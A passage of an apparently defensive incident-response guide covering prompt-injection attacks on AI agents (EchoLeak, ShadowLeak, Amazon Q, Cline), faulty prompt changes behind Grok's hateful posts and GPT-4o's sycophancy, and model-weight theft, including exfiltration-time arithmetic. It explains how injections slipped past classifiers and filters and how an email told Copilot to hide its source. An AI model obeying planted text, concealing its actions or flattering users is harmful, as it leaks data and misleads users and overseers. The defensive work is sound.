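An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but it missed these because the researchers had worded them as a request to a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval put the email into the context alongside internal documents. Copilot then wrote a reply containing the address of an image on the attacker's server, with confidential data inside the address. The employee's application automatically tried to load the image, which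 sent the data to that server without the employee clicking anything.

Two more protections should have prevented this. One was a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's replies, but the researchers used a link format that it did not recognise. The other was a rule limiting which sites the application may contact, but they sent the request through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the reply gave no clue to the source of the attack.

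Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft began repairs that spring and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June, when Aim released its research.

Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. OWASP goes further and says that "no customers were compromised", which would be difficult for anyone but Microsoft to check, because the outgoing request could come from Microsoft's own servers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from a production AI system. If so, the only people known to have used it to take data are the researchers who were testing it.

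*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). A company that repairs critical flaws first would have given EchoLeak higher priority if it used Microsoft's score.

EchoLeak followed an earlier attack of the same kind on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability that a researcher found in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in July 2024, and about six months later Aim had a version that needed no click.

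### Why a fix doesn't close the hole

Microsoft could close each of these routes, but it could not fix the underlying weakness, which is that language models don't reliably separate instructions from data. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that marking outside text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, only adds this distinction to a technology that doesn't have it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

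David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them, as the attacker did with the shop's assistant. Programmers can correct this confusion in conventional software, but for a language model he recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and choosing a different technology if the remaining risk is too high.

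"May never" is a judgement about current models, not a proof, and researchers are still working on the problem. Results so far support that judgement for filters. In April 2026 tests by Deep and colleagues, an attacker that kept adapting broke an input filter after 39 rounds, sooner than any other defence they tried, although it attacked directly rather than through a planted document.

So besides installing a fix, responders have to remove the planted text and its effects, and then limit what the next injection could do.

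### The steps, in order

1. *Suspend the agent's tools and credentials before analysing the text.* Working out what the planted text does may take a day, and the agent can act throughout. The engineer should suspend every credential that the agent could read, including any in configuration files, because an attacker who has a copy no longer needs the agent. After revoking a token, she should try to use it and confirm that it fails. She also shouldn't paste the planted text into another assistant that has tools, since that one might follow it too.
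2. *Quarantine the carrier.* This is the email, document or web page that contains the planted text. The team moves it to a place where investigators can read it but no application can retrieve it. They should copy the original file, because printing or forwarding it may lose the hidden text. If the carrier is somebody else's web page, they save a copy and block the address, since the attacker can change the page at any time.
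3. *Search for other copies.* These may be in mailboxes, code repositories, shared folders and document stores, and people may have forwarded or quoted the email. OWASP describes prompts as indicators of compromise, meaning traces that responders can search for, as they would for a known malicious file. Searching for one wording isn't enough, though. An attacker using EchoLeak could have sent several emails on subjects such as staff training and personnel questions, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*, so that one of them would match whatever the employee asked. Responders should start with the part that the attacker is likely to reuse, such as the address where the data was to go, then search for hidden formatting and for text with a similar meaning.
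4. *List each tool call since first exposure, and reverse what can be reversed.* The list has to begin when the text first entered a context, which may be weeks before the complaint. Responders compare each call with what the user asked for, including the details. A customer may have asked for a new delivery address and got the attacker's.
5. *Clear poisoned memory and rebuild the affected indexes.* The model writes memory notes in its own words, so a note may contain none of the attacker's phrases. Responders find such notes by checking which conversation produced each one. They also rebuild the search index from clean documents, because deleting a file doesn't always delete the passages that the index copied from it.
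6. *Treat other agents that read the output as exposed.* Suppose the assistant writes a summary of every conversation for a second agent that orders spare parts. If a summary repeats the planted instruction, the second agent may follow it with its own tools. The team suspends those tools and goes through the second agent's records in the same way, then moves on to any agent that reads *its* output.

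In the shop example, with invented figures, the search in step 3 first finds two identical emails. A search for the outside address finds nine emails, on five different subjects. The retrieval log shows that 34 conversations between 6 and 24 March had at least one of the nine in context. In those conversations the assistant took 66 actions, which an engineer can read in an hour or two.

| Action | Total | Not what the customer asked for | What the shop can do |
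| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looked up orders | 41 | 5 | Nothing to reverse, but check where the results went |
| Sent an email | 7 | 5 | It can't recall them, so it handles them as output leakage |
| Changed a delivery address | 6 | 1 | Restore the address, or call the carrier if the furniture has left |
| Saved a memory note | 12 | 3 | Delete the note and find the conversations that used it |

Because of the last row, the engineer has to return to step 4. If the assistant loaded the three false notes in four later conversations, none of which contained a planted email, she has 38 conversations to check. If the shop never recorded which conversation each note came from, she can't reliably identify the false ones. She would have to restore the memory as it was before 6 March and lose the legitimate notes the assistant has saved since.

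### Why isolating one machine isn't enough

Responders to a conventional attack often start by disconnecting the infected computer, but a prompt injection may not involve one. If an employee's assistant runs on the provider's servers, it can keep working after the security team takes her laptop. A planted email also stays in her mailbox, and a planted document in a shared folder can affect every colleague whose assistant retrieves it.

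Evidence of a prompt injection may be outside the victim's own systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or her employer's computers. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no sign that anyone used it against real victims.

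Containment therefore has to cover whatever the agent can access. The responder disconnects Gmail from the agent in the account settings, revokes the agent's permission at the mail provider, and asks the AI provider for its records of outgoing requests.

### What CoSAI's playbooks leave undecided

CoSAI has a sample playbook for prompt injection. Software scans user messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for "known adversarial templates". If it finds nothing, the playbook ends. If it finds an injection, the next step depends on where the text came from:

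- From a user's message: suspend the session and have a person review it.
- From web content: rank the document lower, filter it or remove the text.
- From the agent's configuration: take the agent offline.

In all three cases the software then alerts the security team and logs the incident, and the playbook is finished.

In Anna's case, the scan would have missed the email unless the attacker had reused a known wording. Even if the scan had caught it, the playbook has no branch for an email archive. The closest branch, for web content, would have filtered that one email and left the assistant with its email tool. The playbook has no steps for revoking credentials, finding the other eight emails, reversing the address change or checking the agent that orders spare parts.

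The memory-poisoning playbook goes further. It calls for monitoring new notes for odd content or duplicates, suspending access to the suspicious part of the memory, and sending analysts a snapshot. The analysts confirm the attack by comparing the note with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel it, and retrain or reset the agent if the attack affected its planning. The playbook doesn't cover how far back to look or who had already received answers based on the note. The second gap matters when users share a memory. CoSAI itself summarises research in which an ordinary user, with no access to the memory, got a shopping agent to save biased reasoning that later affected its advice to other shoppers. The playbook also has no step for finding the note's source, so if the false note came from a document that is still in the store, the agent may write it again.

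CoSAI's general advice elsewhere in the framework fills some of these gaps, including disabling tools and replacing keys. But security software can run the sample playbooks automatically, and it will only carry out the steps they contain. The best model for the missing steps is CoSAI's playbook for cloud credential theft. Its steps are to disable the keys, reduce excessive permissions, check the access logs to see what the attacker took, and notify the people affected. A team could copy those steps into the injection playbook.

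### A malicious prompt in Amazon's Q Developer

Software can also carry a malicious prompt. In July 2025 an attacker inserted one into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the prompt's commands were meant to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

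The break-in was conventional. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used it to add code to the public repository, and an automatic process included that code in the next release. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the added code ran when the user opened the extension and was supposed to call Q Developer's command-line agent. Customers escaped harm only because the attacker made a syntax error, which caused the call to fail before the agent received the prompt.

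Amazon's technical response covered most of the right steps. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 to prevent further installations. It also published the bad version's hash, which lets companies search their computers for copies, and told customers to remove 1.84.0 even though the code couldn't run. The advice also covered modified copies of the extension, which makes sense because another developer could fix the syntax error without noticing the code's purpose.

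AWS's first public statement was less good. On 23 July it wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change and that the issue had not affected any end-users. Two days later it revised the bulletin to say that the malicious code had shipped with the extension but had failed to execute. Both versions are consistent with nobody having lost a file, but a customer who read only the first could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to remove.

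### The Cline package

In February 2026 an attack on another coding assistant, Cline, did reach users. Cline's public code is on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a bug. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read and sort new issues. Rizwan (2026) writes in Cline's *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could trigger this agent, which could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore take over the agent by writing instructions in an issue.

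The agent had read-only access to the code, but it shared a cache with the nightly job that builds and publishes new versions. An attacker who controlled the agent could put altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. Isolating the agent's machine would not have helped, because that machine was discarded after each run while the cache remained.

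The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and gives his own account as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. The two accounts give this timeline:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw; three later attempts to reach Cline get him only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache |
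| 9 February | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have Cline's credentials and that these still work; he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses an old token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |
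| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, and revokes the right token that day |

The old token was for npm, a public registry from which developers install software. While replacing credentials on 9 February, Cline's staff deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one. Trying the old token would have revealed the mistake in a minute. A more careful reading of the anonymous warning might also have revealed it, as Cline later acknowledged to Khan.

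Version 2.3.0 of the Cline CLI differed from the previous release by one added instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline replaced the release. Automated systems also download packages, so probably fewer than 4,000 people downloaded it. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw that day, so some installations certainly happened.

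Cline says this did little harm. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate project, that the rest of the package was identical to the previous version, and that nobody accessed user data. He also writes that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which is too generous. It is another agent that a planted document could take over, and it has access to the whole computer of someone who doesn't know it is installed.

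LWN's headline overstates how certain it is that the attacker got the token through prompt injection. Khan calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in but writes that the attacker's first step is unclear. He confirmed the flaw by exploiting it in a copy of the repository, but nobody has published the issue that the attacker used, if there was one.

Cline's staff audited every release on all four of its distribution channels, back to the day they added the agent. For npm, they unpacked each published version and compared it file by file with the source code. This is step 4 of the procedure applied to software releases, and it let Cline say that 2.3.0 was the only unauthorised one. An audit of releases can't detect a token that nobody has used yet, which is why a similar audit on 11 February found no problems.

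Cline's repairs deal mostly with access. It removed the agent and barred any successor from running shell commands, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular build. Staff who replace a credential must now check that the old one no longer works.

### Comparing the repairs

A team that has cleaned up after an injection can choose among five kinds of repair, and will probably use several.

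| Repair | Effect on the next attempt | How it fails | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block the wording | Stops exact repeats | The attacker rewords or translates it | Almost none |
| Filter inputs | Stops many crude attempts | The attacker keeps trying until one passes | Some honest documents go missing from answers |
| Remove or narrow a permission | Makes one harmful action impossible | Another tool may do the same harm | Staff do some tasks by hand |
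| Require human approval | Lets a person refuse the action | The person is tired or sees a misleading description | Delay and staff time |
| Separate untrusted text from private data and outbound channels | Leaves nothing to steal or no way to send it | The model can still give a manipulated answer | A redesign, and a less capable assistant |

Blocking the exact wording of the injection is worth doing in the first hour, while other copies may still be in the archive, but it quickly becomes less useful after that.

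A classifier catches more, but an attacker can send as many emails as he likes. If a filter blocks 99% of injections and he sends 200 different ones, two will get through on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will (assuming the filter's mistakes are independent). Filters are more useful as a source of warnings. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

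Narrowing a permission works whatever the attacker writes, as long as ordinary program code enforces the limit. The shop could let the email tool write only to the address in the customer's account. All five leaked order histories would then have gone to the customers themselves. The restriction would inconvenience few customers, because few want their orders sent elsewhere. But the shop must check the assistant's permissions in combination. If the assistant can also change the email address in the account, an injection could make it do that first and then send the orders. Cline's developers had restricted their agent's access to the code but overlooked what it could do through the cache.

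Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse. At ten seconds each, approving 40 address changes a day takes less than seven minutes, but approving 2,000 order lookups takes five and a half hours, and nobody would read them all properly. The approver needs to see an email's actual recipient and content, taken from the tool call, rather than the model's summary, which the attacker may have influenced. Exemptions from approval are another weak point. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes injection flaws in two coding assistants that could run some commands, including file searches, without asking the user, presumably because the designers thought them harmless. Invisible characters could sometimes disguise the commands.

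The most thorough response is to separate untrusted text from the access an attacker could exploit. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, applies his term "lethal trifecta" to systems that combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. David C quotes with approval a simple rule that leads to much the same design: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to Anna's orders than the stranger has.

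The shop could do this with two models. One reads incoming emails, has no tools, and can return only an order number and a choice from a fixed list, such as "late delivery" or "complaint". The other has the tools and sees only that result. The restriction is essential because a free-text summary could carry the planted instruction to the second model. It also makes the assistant less useful, because if a customer explains why a sofa won't fit through the door, the second model receives only the order number and "complaint".

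Even with strict separation, a planted instruction can still change the model's answer. David C describes a recruiter's model that scores CVs and an applicant who hides an instruction in his to approve him. The applicant doesn't need private data or an outbound channel, because he only wants to change the decision. The first of the shop's two models has the same weakness, since a planted instruction could make it label every complaint as a late delivery. Where such decisions matter, somebody has to check a sample of them against the original text, with the hidden parts made visible.

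## Responding to a faulty or unauthorised change of instructions

Investigators sometimes read the whole context, including the hidden parts, and find no planted text because the bad instruction is the operator's own. Someone may have edited the system prompt carelessly or without permission, changed a setting, or moved the application to a new model version. The assistant then misbehaves for users in general, and there may be no attacker to look for. CoSAI asks for version control and an auditable history of prompts, but none of its six sample playbooks covers an operator's own bad change.

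### Telling it apart from an injection

In an invented example, one of the furniture shop's two prompt editors publishes version 42 of the system prompt at 2 p.m. She has replaced the 10% limit on discounts with an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to keep a customer. By 5 p.m. the assistant has offered 25% off to people who asked about delivery dates, chair fabric and a missing screw.

| Evidence | Operator's change | Planted text |
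| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the fault | Unrelated users, whatever they ask | Users whose context contains the planted text |
| When it starts | At or soon after a deployment | When the text first enters somebody's context |
| Replay with retrieval and memory off | The fault stays | The fault disappears |
| Replay on the earlier version | The fault disappears | The fault usually stays |

The shop's engineer replays 100 recorded conversations on versions 41 and 42. Version 42 offers an excessive discount in 22 of them, and in 21 when she turns off retrieval and memory, while version 41 never does. If a planted email were the cause, version 41 would probably have offered the discounts too, and turning off retrieval would have stopped them.

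This pattern has exceptions. Many companies release a change to a few per cent of users first, so the early complaints come from people who seem to have nothing in common. The engineer should therefore group complaints by the version number in the log as well as by time. Conversely, text planted in a document that retrieval fetches for almost every question, such as the delivery policy, will affect almost everyone.

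Comparing products also helps identify the cause. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a set of slides from Google's Trust & Safety team, makes the incident lead responsible for identifying effects across products. If the shop's website and phone app use the same model with different prompts, and only the website misbehaves, the model is probably not the cause.

### Three overlapping changes in Claude Code

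Diagnosis is harder when several things have changed. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable |
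| Clearing old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour, with a bug that repeated this on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. An unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning had suppressed the caching bug in most command-line sessions, including those staff used to test the public version.

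Anthropic restored the longer reasoning on 7 April, but the caching bug continued for another three days. A team that expected the complaints to stop immediately might have concluded that the reasoning setting had not contributed to them. Anthropic could quickly rule out one possible cause, because customers who used the models directly through its API had no such trouble.

The system prompt line had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the harm only by using a broader set of evaluations and ablation, which means removing one line at a time and measuring the difference.

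### From the first complaint to new approval rules

1. *Stop automatic publishing and freeze deployments.* If the assistant posts in public or sends emails, the engineer switches that off first. She also stops scheduled releases, or tonight's may reinstall the bad version while the team is repairing it.
2. *Compare what is running with what somebody approved.* The team needs the full text that reaches the model, captured just before the model receives it. If the engineers compare only the prompt file with its approved copy, they will miss anything that other code adds. They also compare the settings, filters, tools and model version.
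3. *Return the prompt, settings and model together to a known-good version.* Developers tune prompts to a particular model, so an old prompt with a new model may be a combination that nobody has tested. The right version is the last one before the fault began, which may be several releases back. If any of those releases fixed a security hole, the team has to apply that fix again.
4. *Find who or what made the change.* The deployment record gives an account name, but a thief may have used the account, and then the team has a break-in to investigate. If an employee seems to have acted deliberately, the company suspends their access and has someone else collect the logs.
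5. *Deal with outputs that people have already seen or acted on.* The version number in each log record makes them easy to list. In three hours the shop's assistant held 180 conversations and made about 40 excessive offers, and 12 customers placed orders. The shop might honour those 12 and write to the other 28. For public posts, the team saves a copy before deleting anything.
6. *Change the approval rules.* They should cover everything that can alter the model's behaviour, including code that adds text to the prompt. Software should refuse to deploy a version without a second person's approval, because a written policy won't stop someone in a hurry.

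For step 6, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. The furniture shop doesn't have the resources to do all this, but it could save 50 conversations, including some with customers demanding discounts, and replay them before each release.

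### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 it began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations on unrelated subjects. According to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat, an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes.

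xAI restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder reports. It gave no end time, so outsiders can't work out from the statement how long the change was live. Nor did it name the person responsible or publish the text. Grok itself told a user that "some rogue employee" had done it, but that is not evidence.

Fortune (2025) reported that in a similar incident in February, an xAI employee had added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it after users noticed. The company's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompts. This was generous, since users found the instruction only after release, and a review should catch such instructions earlier.

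In May xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot added old instructions to its prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI used ablation to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others told it to reflect the tone of the post and reply like a human. These lines led Grok to answer hateful posts with more hatred.

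xAI disabled the bot after 16 hours, deleted the old instructions and reworked the system. Musk had earlier given another explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both can be true. Some users did provoke the bot, but xAI's own instructions had made it easy to provoke, and Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

Grok had already published the posts before xAI acted. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes one that claimed to identify a woman in a video and accused her of celebrating children's deaths. The post tagged an X account that appears to have been unconnected to her. The Decoder found that some of the offensive posts had disappeared while others remained accessible. Deleting a post like the one NPR describes is not enough, because readers who saw the accusation may still believe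 it.

xAI's repair in May turned out to be too narrow.

| Promise in May | What happened in July |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the system prompts | The line about offending people was missing from the published history |
| Prevent prompt changes without review | The instructions arrived through a code update, not an edit to the prompt |
| Monitor answers around the clock | The fault ran overnight, and at least three hours passed between the first sighting and the shutdown |

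Willison found the gap in the published history. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically with each deployment. This would help only if the public copy also included text that other code adds. The three hours are a minimum, because xAI noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8" and the 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. A monitoring team with permission to switch the bot off could have acted sooner.

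In xAI's defence, the two incidents had different causes, and a control against disobedient employees can't be expected to catch an accident in the code. But the monitoring team was supposed to respond whatever the cause, and the review rule covered only one of the ways text could reach the model.

An approved instruction complicates xAI's account of the cause. On 8 July, before xAI had given an explanation, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the company had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The published prompt also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. The Decoder reported that xAI removed that line the same night, but xAI later left it off its list of the lines responsible. If xAI is right about the cause, restoring the published prompt alone would have left the harmful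 instructions in place. Outsiders can't check whether the approved line contributed, because they can't repeat xAI's experiments.

Approval rules also don't help when the people who approve a change want its effect. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of its test questions. Many of these updates were short prompt edits.

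X was again investigating racist posts by Grok in March 2026. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) attributes the posts to user prompts and mentions no change of instructions, so they are weak evidence about whether xAI now controls its releases properly.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had passed its whole approval process. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

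OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller account of the update. During training, OpenAI scores a model's responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

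The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to like a model that agrees with them, and their approval would have counted in the update's favour. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and now describes this as "the wrong call".

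OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also plans to let volunteers try some models early. The most useful change is probably its commitment to block a launch over bad behaviour even when its metrics look good. In April, OpenAI had the testers' warning but gave it too little weight. The commitment depends on someone's willingness to delay a popular model because a few colleagues feel uneasy about it.

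### Why restoring the prompt may not be enough

OpenAI had to replace the model because the sycophancy was largely in the weights. A milder case shows how a habit can persist after the prompt that encouraged it is removed. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects this with Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality with its own system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

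While training the model for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures. The metaphors spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, and some of the model's text mentioning goblins ended up in later training data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 launched without it, but had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

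The same could happen to the furniture shop if it fine-tuned a model on its assistant's conversations. It should keep the conversations from the three hours of version 42 out of the training data, or a future model may learn to give away 25% without any instruction to do so.

The fault can also persist in the assistant's memory. Under version 42, the assistant may have saved a note that a customer is entitled to 25% off, and it will treat that note as fact under version 41. Open conversations also contain the earlier offers, which the model may honour or repeat. The team should delete or correct such notes, then start new conversations on the restored version.

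Outputs published under faulty instructions can also affect a model after those instructions are removed, because the model may find them online. In July 2025, users asked xAI's new model, Grok 4, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, as xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The meme came from output produced under old instructions that were no longer in place. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts.

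### When an emergency prompt edit is worth the risk

A prompt edit takes effect within minutes, while a model rollback may take a day. But a rushed edit has had little testing and may change answers unrelated to the fault. It can also hide the fault from investigators, unless they have saved the earlier version for replay.

It's hard to say how much OpenAI's Sunday-night edit achieved. Willison (2025) compared copies of the GPT-4o prompt from before and after the edit. The earlier copy included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, much like the one xAI blamed in July. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the launch prompt had caused unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". OpenAI later attributed the problem mostly to training and said the edit had mitigated much of the harm. Both the prompt and the training may have contributed,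 but OpenAI evidently did not think the edit was enough, because it replaced the model the next day.

The decision depends mainly on how long the full rollback will take. Suppose a new model version had introduced the shop's excessive discounts, which occurred in 20% of its 60 conversations an hour and cost $50 each.

- Loss while the fault continues: 60 × 0.20 × $50 = $600 an hour
- Loss during a five-hour rollback: $3,000
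- Saving from an edit that takes half an hour and stops 80% of the excessive offers: 4.5 × $600 × 0.80 = $2,160

If a bad edit would cost the shop another $5,000, the edit is worth making as long as the chance of it going wrong is below 43% ($2,160 ÷ $5,000). The engineer can only guess at that chance, but it should be much lower for a single added line that a colleague has read and tried on 20 saved conversations. If the rollback takes half an hour, the edit saves nothing.

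The edit should have an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in the prompt permanently without review. A prompt edit is also the wrong measure where ordinary software can prevent the harm. If the shop's checkout can reject discounts above 10%, the engineer should turn that limit on. Customers will still complain when the checkout refuses an offer they have in writing, but the shop can decide each case before it loses any money.

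## Responding to stolen, copied or tampered models

Restoring an earlier version of a model works when the provider controls every copy and can trust the one it restores. After a theft, someone else can run the model whatever the provider does. After tampering, the stored version may be compromised too. A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights, by training another model on large numbers of its answers.

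### When somebody has taken the weights

1. *Confirm what left.* An intruder may have opened the file, copied it to another internal machine or sent it outside, and responders need different logs for each. The storage log identifies the account that read the weights, and the network log gives the number of bytes sent and their destination. If only 40 gigabytes went out during the intrusion, a file of 1,000 gigabytes can't have left whole by that route. Responders also check for training code, adapters and passwords that were stored beside the weights.
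2. *Cut access.* The team disables the accounts involved and closes the outbound route. It then does the same for every other place that holds the weights, including backups, test machines and the servers that answer customers. It shouldn't delete the originals, which investigators will need for comparison.
3. *Rotate keys.* This covers every credential on the machines the intruder reached, and the keys that encrypt the stored weights. A new encryption key protects only future copies. If the thief took the encrypted file and the old key together, the old key will still open it.
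4. *Trace copies.* Staff search model-sharing sites, forums and file-sharing networks for the file's hash. A compressed or further-trained copy has a different hash, so the team should also put a set of unusual questions to any suspect model and compare its answers with those it recorded from its own.
5. *Assess what a holder can do without the provider's safeguards.* The answer determines whom the provider has to warn and how quickly.

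In step 1, the team may find that the intruder took only a key to the hosted model. That can still be expensive. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals use or resell a victim's access to a model. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. The provider can stop the charges by revoking the key.

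### What an outbound limit buys

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing this size by the connection speed gives the least time a thief would need to copy the model.

- At 100 megabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
- At 10 gigabits per second: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

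Few teams could read an alert, confirm it and close the connection in 13 minutes, but they could in 22 hours, even if nobody read a midnight alert until morning. The limit is useful only if there is an alert, because a thief who goes unnoticed can wait the full 22 hours.

The thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces 1 TB to 250 GB but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

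| Outbound speed | 1 TB | Compressed to 250 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |

A limit on outbound data has to cover everything that leaves the part of the network where the weights are, because a patient thief would spread the transfer over several machines. The limit can be strict because text takes up so little space. For example, a hypothetical provider sends customers 20 million replies a day of 4 kilobytes each, or 80 gigabytes in total. If it caps outbound traffic at 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 50 days to copy the full 1,000-gigabyte file of weights, or 12.5 days to copy a compressed 250-gigabyte version.

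The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 take the same approach. According to The Vanguard USA, they advise developers to let agents reach only the network addresses on a strict list, through a monitored gateway, and to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. However, a cap does little to protect small files. An adapter, a file of adjustments that an organisation trains to specialise a larger model, may be only 200 megabytes, which takes 16 seconds to transfer at 100 megabits per second.

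### Llama in 2023 and Mistral in 2024

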